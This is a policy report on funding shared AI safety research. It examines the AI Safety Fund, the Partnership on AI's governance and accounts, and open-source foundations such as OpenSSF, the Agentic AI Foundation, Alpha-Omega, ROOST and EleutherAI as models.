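### Did the research need a shared fund?

The AI Safety Fund's best-documented results come from its early grants. With this funding, the non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research, some with photographs and microscope images. Developers can use the test to measure whether a model's advice might help someone do dangerous work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, SecureBio completed it in early 2025, and it is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

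Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, produced about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could help with bacterial threats. In June 2025 it was still waiting for a review of whether the material was safe to publish. Both organisations also received grants in the second round.

If the benchmarks cost about as much as the average second-round grant, any of the four corporate donors could have paid for both without a pooled fund. The benefit of pooling was that rivals are more likely to trust a test that no single developer commissioned, since a company could favour questions its own model handles safely. But an independent foundation could have provided that assurance by paying for the whole test itself.

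The Frontier Model Forum has also funded research with only one partner. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, are paying for a large laboratory study of whether AI helps beginners carry out a biological procedure. One group can use an AI model, while the other can use only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and security experts will review the results and decide whether and when to release them.

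The Alignment Project has produced fewer results so far, because most of its projects could run well into 2027. Its grants cover a wide range of subjects. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict.

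An ordinary science agency could have paid for the economics project, which probably needs little computing power. A coalition that includes a cloud company makes more sense for the Stanford project, because the researchers want to test their method at a larger scale.

Pooling money had its clearest benefit after the applications arrived, when new backers added £12 million to the £15 million the Alignment Project had when the call opened. The original sum was enough for about 33 grants at the eventual average of £450,000, and the addition, nearly half of it from OpenAI, paid for about 27 more. The new backers could fund proposals that experts had already reviewed, without hiring staff or running their own competition.

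This benefit comes from sharing applications, and donors can do that without pooling their money. The AI Safety Fund asked applicants for permission to show strong proposals to other philanthropists, who could then pay for projects the fund had no money to support.

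## The Partnership on AI after ten years

The Partnership on AI is an American charity that brings together technology companies, universities, campaign groups and foundations to write guidance on developing and using AI responsibly. It is seven years older than the AI Safety Fund and has already met several problems that a shared research fund would face, such as balancing rival companies against their critics and replacing its founders' money. But its main role is to bring organisations together, and it has given away very little money.

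### Six companies and six outsiders

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, according to the organization's *Progress Through Partnership*, and announced it that September. Its interim leaders, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came from competing companies. Apple joined the board in January 2017.

The six company directors served on the board with six people from outside industry. The bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and non-profit organisations, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Google and DeepMind take turns in one seat, so Google doesn't get two votes.

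If the board decides by simple majority, either half can block a proposal but needs support from the other half to pass one. The board must approve every new partner, so company directors who voted together could keep out a campaign group they disliked.

ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a summary of the charity's tax returns, lists the 2017 directors. The outside directors included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union, the economist Jason Furman and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory at the time. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. A new fund would do better to classify directors by whether their employer sells AI than by the employer's legal form.

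The board's chairs have also come from founding companies. Horvitz was chair until 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple was chair by 2025. Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation was vice-chair for most of Horvitz's time, and the foundation gave the Partnership $800,000 over two and a half years from 2020. The Ford Foundation, another donor, gained a seat on the board in 2024.

Funders therefore sit on both halves of the board, which the Health Effects Institute's rules would forbid. Their power over the Partnership's research is limited, because directors approve the overall strategy but don't decide what individual projects find or recommend.

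### More than a hundred partners

By 2024 the Partnership had 128 partners in 16 countries, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Its 2025 partner list includes Apple, OpenAI, JPMorganChase, UNICEF, the Associated Press and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Each for-profit partner makes an annual contribution.

Anthropic is not on the list, although its chief executive was one of the Partnership's first directors. Many partners use or study AI but don't build it. Such a membership is useful for writing guidance on news media or employment, but less useful for questions that only a few developers can answer, such as how to secure the weights of an unreleased model.

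The developers seem to have thought so. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all belonged to the Partnership in 2023 when they and Anthropic created the Frontier Model Forum, and then the AI Safety Fund. They could have asked the Partnership, which already had a balanced board and a charity's tax status, to run a research fund, but they chose a new trade association with four members. Speed and confidentiality may explain the choice, as may a wish to work without critics on the board.

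### Eight years of accounts

The Partnership on AI began with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Its tax returns show how long this seed money lasted:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.45m | $0.83m | $6.63m | $6.63m |
| 2018 | $10.25m | $2.99m | $7.26m | $13.89m |
| 2019 | $6.14m | $7.25m | –$1.10m | $12.78m |
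| 2020 | $7.72m | $8.48m | –$0.76m | $12.02m |
| 2021 | $6.02m | $8.48m | –$2.46m | $9.56m |
| 2022 | $6.58m | $8.00m | –$1.42m | $8.14m |
| 2023 | $6.46m | $8.00m | –$1.55m | $6.59m |
| 2024 | $9.02m | $8.37m | $0.65m | $7.24m |

In its first two years the Partnership recorded $17.7 million of revenue and spent only $3.8 million, partly because it had few staff. Its first executive director, Terah Lyons, arrived in October 2017. The Partnership then ran deficits for five years, totaling $7.3 million, which used up slightly more than half of its reserve.

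Those deficits may look worse than they were. American accounting rules generally count a firm multi-year pledge as income in the year the donor makes it. Some of the revenue the Partnership recorded in 2017 and 2018 was therefore probably meant for later years, and the founders may always have expected it to spend that money down.

The Partnership spent an average of $8.0 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so its $13.9 million reserve alone would have lasted about 21 months. But new income averaged $6.6 million a year, and the reserve only had to cover the difference. The hypothetical research fund in the earlier budget ran short sooner because it spent $10 million a year from the start, before its dues had grown. A real fund could copy the Partnership by raising money first and hiring slowly, though researchers would have to wait longer for grants.

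The Partnership's revenue rose by 40% in 2024, producing its first surplus since 2018. It ended the year with enough net assets for about ten months of spending. It's too early to conclude that regular income has replaced the seed money. If revenue in 2024 had only matched the average of the previous five years, the Partnership would have lost another $1.8 million.

It has also found a modest source of income that doesn't depend on donors. In 2024 it earned $523,230 in rent, apparently by subletting office space, and paid $637,513 for its own rent, utilities and cleaning. The two returns list 38 employees in 2020 and 28 in 2024, although total spending was about the same.

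### Companies and foundations as donors

The Partnership started on grants from six technology companies, but in 2025 philanthropy supplied 47% of its revenue and companies supplied 53%. If every company left, it might survive as a smaller organisation funded by philanthropy.

A few large donors still provide much of the Partnership on AI's funding. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 includes the public-support test for charities, which counted gifts from each donor only up to a 2% limit, about $701,000 for 2020 to 2024. Donors gave $15.0 million above that limit, out of $33.3 million in total gifts.

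The return doesn't show how many donors exceeded the limit. If there were ten, they gave about $22 million, or two-thirds of all gifts ($15.0 million plus ten times $701,000). The Partnership still passed the test, with 52% of its support counted as public against a required third. A charity can therefore meet the legal standard for broad support while depending heavily on a few donors.

### Gifts that companies can't earmark

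The Partnership treats its "primary corporate funding" as general support, which companies cannot earmark for a particular purpose. For example, a company that sells image generators can't give $500,000 on condition that the Partnership spend it on the benefits of AI art, or that none of it go to a project on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people).

The money is also legally a charitable gift, not a payment for services. In practice it resembles membership dues, because for-profit partners give every year, but a company can't demand a particular report in return. An older version of the Partnership on AI's page, which still referred to Meta as Facebook, contains the same wording.

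The word "primary" allows companies to give other money on different terms, and the rule does not cover foundations. At the end of 2023, donors had restricted about $1.0 million of the Partnership's $6.6 million in net assets to particular uses or periods. Foundations often make grants for a named project, and they can steer an agenda this way as effectively as a company can.

The larger gap is that a company that dislikes a project can give less the next year. A research fund could adopt the same ban on earmarking, but it should combine it with multi-year pledges. The fund would then have time to publish an unwelcome study and find another donor before the money stopped.

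### Very little money for outside research

The Partnership made grants of $127,500 in 2019 and $222,869 in 2020, according to line 13 of its Form 990, the annual tax return for American charities (Partnership on AI, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, 2023, covering 2020). Grants were only 2.6% of its spending in 2020.

The grants were also small. Intellispect's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a profile in a database of charities, lists 14 grants since 2019 totaling $335,219, an average of about $24,000. The total is slightly less than the sum of the two figures in the tax return, so the database may leave out the smallest awards.

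The Partnership made no grants in 2023 or 2024. Its 2024 spending of $8.37 million consisted of $5.81 million in salaries and benefits and $2.56 million in other expenses. All of its 2023 spending also fell into these two categories.

Most of the money therefore pays for the Partnership's own staff, who organise meetings, write reports and do some research. They have occasionally done technical safety work, such as SafeLife, a simulated environment for testing whether AI agents could learn a task without causing unnecessary side effects. Outside laboratories did not compete for SafeLife's funding.

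The Partnership would need to more than double its 2024 revenue to add a programme awarding $10 million a year. It would also need reviewers, grant contracts and a way to keep its company directors out of the selection. Its contacts from ten years of convening would help, but it has no record of choosing good research on that scale.

### Baidu and Access Now leave

In October 2018 the search company Baidu became the first Chinese company to join the Partnership. Wired reported in June 2020 that Baidu had left, at a time of worsening relations between the United States and China, and that the cost of membership was one of the reasons given.

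If Baidu left mainly because of cost, its departure is weak evidence about the partnership's neutrality, since companies often drop memberships. Losing Baidu still left a body founded by American companies without its only large Chinese developer. The 2025 partner list includes the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, but not Baidu. Research groups can maintain some contact between the US and China, but they can't make commitments on behalf of a company that trains models.

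Access Now's resignation that October was more damaging to the Partnership's claim to balance industry and civil society. In its letter, the group complained that member companies' attitudes had changed little, that civil society's role was shrinking, and that the Partnership had not got companies to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership's approach to ethics and risk. It wanted an outright ban on some technologies, including facial recognition that allows mass surveillance.

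These are two different complaints. Any broad membership body would struggle to resolve the disagreement over a ban. Several founding companies had sold facial recognition, and a group that needs their agreement is unlikely to recommend banning it. Such a group can still do useful work on how to test or label the technology, but an organisation that thinks it shouldn't exist has good reason to leave.

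The complaint about consultation is more serious, because consultation is the Partnership's purpose. The Partnership promises on its governance page to make "independent determinations", which partners contribute to but none can dictate. This limits any one company's control over the Partnership, but it does not oblige companies to answer campaign groups or even to attend meetings with them.

Access Now was one of many non-profit partners, and others had a different view. The American Civil Liberties Union was still a partner in 2025 and still had someone on the board. It may have found the meetings useful or thought that leaving would achieve even less.

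The resignation probably cost the Partnership little money, since the annual contribution applies to for-profit partners. Revenue fell by 22% in 2021, when Lyons also left, but the accounts don't explain why. A membership body that depends on companies for money can lose its critics without immediately affecting its budget. It should therefore have another warning system, such as a yearly vote by non-profit partners on whether companies are responding to them.

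### What the meetings produced

The Partnership's clearest product is the AI Incident Database, which it launched in 2020. The database has more than 1,000 reports of harm or failure involving AI systems, so developers can look up mistakes others have made. In 2022 the database moved to a separate non-profit, which was sensible because some of the incidents involve products made by the Partnership's donors.

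The Partnership may also have helped bring about the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from and how it was edited. The Partnership says that conversations between members at its 2019 partners' meeting inspired the coalition, which Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC helped found in 2021. They might have worked together anyway, but it is plausible that regular meetings made it easier.

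Most of the other output is guidance. The Partnership has published recommendations on documenting AI systems, deciding when to publish risky research, and ensuring fair treatment of the workers who label training data. In 2023 it added guidance on releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. Its more recent work is on AI agents. One report found that the software tools for building agents don't consistently keep the records that companies need to monitor the agents.

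Governments have used some of this material. The Partnership says that in 2024 NIST cited it in three documents, and that other American agencies, including the Departments of Labor and State, also cited it. These citations are good evidence that officials read the guidance and found it helpful, but they don't show that any developer followed it.

### Did members change what they do?

The best evidence concerns the Synthetic Media Framework, a set of recommendations for companies that make or distribute AI-generated images, audio and video. It includes advice on getting consent from the people shown and telling audiences when AI has changed something. Ten organisations, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, supported it at its launch in 2023.

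The Partnership required each supporter to write a case study on how it applied the recommendations. It published 16 in 2024, and 18 organisations had contributed by 2025. This requirement is stronger than signing a statement of principles, because a company has to describe something it has done and outsiders can check the description.

But the supporters chose their own examples. A platform could write about one feature that labels AI-generated videos well and leave out another that doesn't label them at all. The case studies also lack a comparison with companies that never joined. A researcher could sample AI-generated posts on supporters' platforms and on similar platforms that never joined, from before and after 2023, and count how many were labeled. Even a clear difference might reflect the kind of company that joins rather than the effect of joining.

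The Partnership also reports that Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on data workers in 2022. If DeepMind changed its contracts or pay as a result, auditors could confirm this by comparing the terms before and after. The same year, Meta cited the Partnership's publication norms when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. The citation is weaker evidence of the Partnership's influence than a change in contracts or pay would be, since Meta might have released the model in the same way without the norms.

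Facial recognition shows how hard it is to credit the Partnership with changes in its members' conduct. In June 2020, four months before Access Now resigned, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales to American police. All three companies were founders of the Partnership, and Access Now cared about the issue. But the companies acted within days of one another during nationwide protests against police violence, which are a more likely cause than any guidance from the Partnership.

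There is reasonable evidence that the Partnership has helped members write shared guidance and that some have applied parts of it. There is much less evidence that it made a company give up something profitable. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the Partnership or its members, who have an interest in a favourable account.

### The plan to track promises

The Partnership's plans for its second decade address this weakness. In its tenth-anniversary material, it says that responsible AI now needs evidence that organisations are keeping their commitments. It is launching a public tracker called the Global AI Progress Hub and an annual Measures of Progress Report.

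The hub will invite organisations to describe their actions, progress and outcomes. It will begin with the Partnership's members and later include commitments from international AI summits. The report will then assess whether the actions in the hub have had real effects. A working group of partners and independent outsiders will guide the report's methods. The report will appear every year, so readers should be able to see whether a company that promised something in one edition has done it by the next.

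These projects will run alongside a strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 focused on trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. Technical safety research is not among those themes, so the Partnership doesn't seem to be preparing to fund research.

The hub could still be valuable to a fund that wanted to study whether developers keep their safety promises, because the fund would first need a reliable list of those promises. Researchers now have to compile such lists themselves from company policies, summit declarations and press releases, and companies sometimes revise the originals.

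Inviting companies to submit evidence weakens the tracker, because they will want to report the promises they have kept but can leave out those they have broken. Suppose ten developers promise to let outsiders test their models, six do so and four say nothing. A tracker that contains only submissions would show six successes out of six. The Partnership could avoid this by listing every public commitment itself, marking those for which it has no evidence and letting outsiders submit evidence too.

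The Partnership will also assess its own donors. Companies provide about half of its income and half of its directors, and some of them will have missed commitments. The rule that directors don't decide project findings should help. A stronger safeguard would be giving people outside the partner community the final say on each edition, much as the Health Effects Institute has a separate committee review its studies. The first edition to name a large donor and a commitment it missed would be better evidence of independence than the bylaws.

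## What open-source foundations show about shared upkeep

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change. Most companies build their products on it, and much of it depends on a few maintainers, the people who fix faults and decide which changes to accept. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, estimated in IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026) that the 500 most used projects usually have one to five developers each.

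OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors, is the best-known example of neglected open-source software. The Christian Science Monitor's *Major tech companies back 'Heartbleed' prevention measure* reported that OpenSSL protected two-thirds of the world's websites while its volunteers received about $2,000 a year in donations. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Any large internet company could easily have paid for another developer, but none had to, because they could use the code without paying.

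Open-source foundations organise the upkeep of shared code. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, is the largest and supports more than 1,300 projects. It mainly hosts projects by holding trademarks and money, employing staff and running meetings for developers, most of whom work elsewhere. A few of its projects also make grants.

### A board for the money and a committee for the code

A typical Linux Foundation project has a governing board that controls the budget and a technical committee that controls the code. Companies buy places on the board, and developers can earn places on the committee through their work.

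The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project that works to make open-source code more secure, is fairly close to this model. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) lets each company in the top membership tier appoint a director to the board. Ordinary members elect one director for every ten members, up to three. Anyone may contribute, even if their employer pays no dues, and active contributors elect six of the nine members of the technical council. The board appoints the other three. The council sets the technical direction and recommends what to fund, but the board approves the budget.

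The charter has two rules that a research fund could copy. Companies under common ownership get at most two votes on either body, and the board can't turn away an applicant for competing with existing members. The Linux Foundation takes 9% of the first $1 million that OpenSSF receives each year and 6% of the rest, to cover accounts, membership records and personnel. At those rates, a fund with an annual income of $10 million would pay its host $630,000. The fund would still need money for scientific review, which is a large cost at the Health Effects Institute.

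Other projects give contributors less power. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) looks after Kubernetes, a program for running software across many computers. CNCF's *Governing Board* says the board helps set the foundation's overall scope and otherwise leaves technical decisions to a committee. But CNCF lists six of the committee's eleven members as chosen by the board and only one as chosen by the maintainers.

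Even elections by contributors favour companies, because companies can pay people to contribute. The six elected members of OpenSSF's technical council in 2026 work for IBM, Google, Kusari, GitHub, Intel and Microsoft. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it has the maximum of two seats. The three appointed members also work for companies.

A hostile contributor can also earn control of a project. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making helpful changes, and the overworked volunteer in charge had come to trust this person as a fellow maintainer. Open code helped the engineer trace the problem, but he found it only because he was investigating why some logins were half a second slow.

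### Dues at the Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Linux Foundation control of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. MCP became one of three founding projects of the new Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open software for AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block started the foundation with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

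Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* gives these annual dues for 2026:

| Tier | Already in the Linux Foundation | New to the Linux Foundation | Place on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000 | $370,000 | One guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 | Election to a shared seat |
| Silver, 5,000 or more employees | $75,000 | $95,000 | None |
| Silver, under 100 employees | $5,000 | $10,000 | None |
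| Associate | Free | Free | None, and no vote |

Only approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can be associates. All eight Platinum places are taken, so a ninth company can't buy equal influence.

The Platinum members' dues come to $2.8 million a year at the lower rate. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) lists 18 companies that had just joined as Gold members. Together they would owe at least $3.6 million, more than the Platinum members, but at the time all the Gold members shared one director.

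Nalley, an AWS employee who chairs the board, also describes a technical committee made up of one representative from each Platinum company. A July 2026 list from the Agentic AI Foundation shows the same arrangement. Seats on the committee depend on dues, and the committee reviews proposals for new projects, so the eight highest-paying companies largely decide which projects the foundation will support.

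Contributors have more power within each project. Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves no seats for companies, and its maintainers keep their roles if they change employers. One reason for these rules is to prevent capture by a single organisation, according to MCP's explanation of them. But two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and one of them, David Soria Parra, worked for Anthropic in February 2026. An OpenAI engineer is both a core maintainer of MCP and a member of the foundation's board, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*. The groups that control the money and the code therefore overlap.

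Companies have nevertheless been keen to join. The foundation had 247 members by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members, Gaining Major Financial Services Players* (2026). Huawei and Alibaba are Gold members, even though the host is American. As with RISC-V, openly published specifications make it easier for Chinese companies to take part. Other companies have moved projects to the same host. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia started to develop open technology for AI security, moved there in September 2026, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*.

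### From Heartbleed to Alpha-Omega

The Linux Foundation responded to Heartbleed with a pooled fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The foundation's executive director, Jim Zemlin, called companies and asked each for $100,000 a year for at least three years. He told MPR News' *Tech giants pony up cash to help prevent another heartbleed* (2014) that he was following the maxim "Never let a good crisis go to waste". Less than three weeks after the flaw became public, a dozen companies had agreed to contribute a total of $3.6 million.

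The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* argued that raising money through a neutral organisation would let the funded projects stay independent. The fund was neutral between technology companies, but it had no firewall between its funders and its governance. Every contributing company had a seat on the steering committee, eWEEK reported, and outside experts sat on an advisory board.

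Five more companies had joined by the end of May, when the Linux Foundation (2014) announced the first grants. The grants went to OpenSSL, OpenSSH (which secures remote logins) and the Network Time Protocol (which keeps computers' clocks synchronized). OpenSSL's grant paid for two full-time developers, and a separate grant paid for an audit of its code. By February 2015, companies had committed roughly $5.5 million over three years, according to Kerner (2015). That June, the Linux Foundation (2015) announced nearly $500,000 for three more projects.

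This money gave OpenSSL paid developers and a professional review. The initiative also created a badge for projects that follow good security practice. But the first three-year pledges ran out around 2017, and many less famous projects still had no paid maintainer. In August 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative into the new OpenSSF, which still runs the badge program.

In December 2021 another severe flaw became public in Log4j, a tool maintained by a small group of volunteers that records what a program does. The following May, OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation presented a security plan that would cost about $150 million over two years. Companies initially pledged about $30 million, a fifth of the total. OpenSSF has since archived its working group on securing critical projects, although other groups have taken over some of the work.

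Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation's main grant programme for open-source security, began in February 2022 with $5 million from Microsoft and Google. It pays for security staff and audits at important projects. According to Linux Foundation (2026), it had made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million by March 2026, an average of roughly $290,000 each. AWS credits it with helping to fix critical flaws in Node.js, which runs many web services, and in PyPI, the main library of Python packages. AWS is a donor, so its assessment is not independent.

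### What AI companies gave in 2026

AI has made the maintainers' work harder. Models can search code for flaws much faster than people can check the resulting reports, many of which are wrong or trivial. The maintainer of cURL, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed him, according to Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* (2026).

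On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* counts these as five donors, with GitHub under Microsoft and DeepMind under Google. AWS gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, about a later security programme, mentions $2.5 million from Anthropic, which may be its share of the same money. The five probably gave equal amounts, but the foundation hasn't published the full breakdown.

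The $12.5 million is more than the eight original donors promised the AI Safety Fund in 2023, and four of the five companies were among those donors. But companies don't always prefer software security to safety research. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is about $7.5 million, three times a one-fifth share of the open-source money.

Project Glasswing also shows when a developer will share a restricted model. Anthropic offered participants, including the Linux Foundation, up to $100 million in credits to use Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, to find and fix flaws in important software. It also gave $4 million in cash, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Apache is using that gift and $250,000 from Alpha-Omega to start a responsible AI programme, for which it wants to raise $10 million. The two gifts cover 17.5% of that goal.

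Kroah-Hartman warned that grants alone would not solve the problem, because maintainers need help sorting through reports. Techzine's *Linux Foundation Receives $12.5 Million for Open Source Security* noted that the March announcement gave few practical details. A useful measure of success would compare how long projects take to fix serious flaws before and after a grant. Counting the flaws found would be misleading, because better AI models will find more flaws whether or not anyone fixes them.

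### ROOST's safety tools

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) applies the open-source approach to online safety, especially children's safety. Many platforms need the same tools and small ones can't afford to build them, so ROOST faces a problem of upkeep similar to that of a shared AI safety fund. But it does little of the research on controlling advanced AI that such a fund would support.

ROOST launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics housed it during its setup, and its founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, Eric Schmidt and several foundations, according to ROOST (2025). They raised more than $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). McKay says in *Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and Discord Form Child Safety Group* that this was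 for the first four years, or about $6.75 million a year until early 2029, so ROOST hasn't yet had to replace its seed money.

The companies also supply technical help, according to Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*. One of ROOST's first tools, Osprey, began as software Discord built to investigate abuse on its own service. Discord can benefit when other platforms improve the code, and small platforms get a tool they could not have built themselves.

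Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* welcomed ROOST as a possible reversal of the platforms' retreat from safety work. But companies already have strong reasons to support ROOST's tools. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, and advertisers don't want to appear beside it. Their early support for ROOST is therefore weak evidence that they would pay for research that doesn't help them meet a legal duty.

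### How EleutherAI outgrew its volunteers

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. They worked in their spare time and used donated computing power, first from Google and later from the cloud company CoreWeave. They released a large set of training text called the Pile, then a series of models that anyone could download and study.

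Volunteers could do a lot this way, but they had other jobs, and larger models needed more sustained work. In March 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute with paid staff. Its early backers included the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the design company Canva and the investor Nat Friedman. Coefficient Giving later gave it about $2.6 million for research that included interpretability.

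EleutherAI's most useful contributions to safety research are probably tools. The Language Model Evaluation Harness lets researchers run the same tests on different models. Pythia is a family of 16 models, each released with 154 versions saved during training, so researchers can see when a behaviour first appears. An outside laboratory can do this work without access to a company's newest model.

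EleutherAI also does its own safety research. In 2025 it worked with the AI Security Institute to test whether removing text about dangerous biology from an open model's training data could make the model safer. Up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject failed to undo the effect of the filtering, which did little harm to the models' other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

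Stability AI, one of EleutherAI's donors, ran into financial trouble in 2024, and its chief executive resigned that March. EleutherAI, which already had other donors, kept operating. It had also published its code and models, so no backer could take them away.

### When a backer leaves

| Body | Who pays the people doing the work | Effect of losing a backer |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Mostly the developers' own employers | Each Platinum member pays at least $350,000 and may also employ maintainers |
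| Alpha-Omega | Grants to projects and other foundations | A fifth of the 2026 gift, if the five companies gave equally |
| ROOST | Its own budget, with engineers from partner companies | Untested, as its seed money should last until 2029 |
| EleutherAI | Its own budget and volunteers, with donated computing power | Survived Stability AI's troubles |

If a large company left the Agentic AI Foundation, the loss would be greater than the company's dues. The foundation receives at least $6.4 million a year from the eight Platinum companies and the 18 Gold companies that Nalley named, assuming they all pay the listed rates. It would lose no more than about 5% of that if one Platinum member left. But if the company also moved five engineers to other work, the projects could lose more in labour than the foundation lost in dues. MCP lets maintainers keep their positions when they change jobs, but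 this helps only if their new employer gives them time for the work.

Alpha-Omega, by contrast, can pay a maintainer whom no company wants to employ, but that person's salary depends on the next grant. EleutherAI's volunteers could keep working without money, though they would struggle to train a large model without donated computers. A research fund would be most like Alpha-Omega, since most of the fund's grantees would have no other employer willing to pay for the same project.

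### Where the comparison fails

Companies need working shared code more urgently than they need AI safety research. OpenAI uses Kubernetes to run its large models, and Google's Android is built on Linux, so a serious fault in either program could quickly interrupt their business. But a developer can sell a model for years without knowing whether a new theory of AI deception is right. Companies gave OpenSSL only $2,000 a year while relying on it every day, so they are likely to underfund research whose benefits are less certain.

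Research findings can also hurt the company that pays for them. A flaw in OpenSSL affected thousands of organisations, which could all install the same fix without admitting fault. A study showing that a model hides its intentions would implicate one developer's product. There might be no fix, regulators might delay the model's release, and customers might choose a rival.

Success is also harder to judge in safety research than in software maintenance. A maintainer can test a repair before releasing it, and users will complain if it breaks something. A safety study may take years to prove useful, or may look convincing and turn out to be wrong. A fund therefore needs reviewers who can judge an idea before anyone has used it.

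For the same reason, a research fund should be careful about letting contributors elect its committee. Contributors to an open-source project mostly want code that works for them and their employers, but many of a research fund's contributors would be applicants or grantees choosing the people who decide on their grants. If the fund counted published safety research as contribution, large AI companies could win seats by employing more researchers, much as companies now fill OpenSSF's technical council. Researchers could still nominate candidates, as long as people without a pending application made the final choice.

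The open-source model fits the tools of safety research much better than its findings. Companies and academics need testing software that works with new models, and someone has to replace test questions that have leaked into training data. Companies might pay annual dues for this work because it saves each of them from doing it alone. A fund could put those dues in a separate maintenance budget. It could then use endowment income or irrevocable multi-year gifts to pay for research that might embarrass its members.
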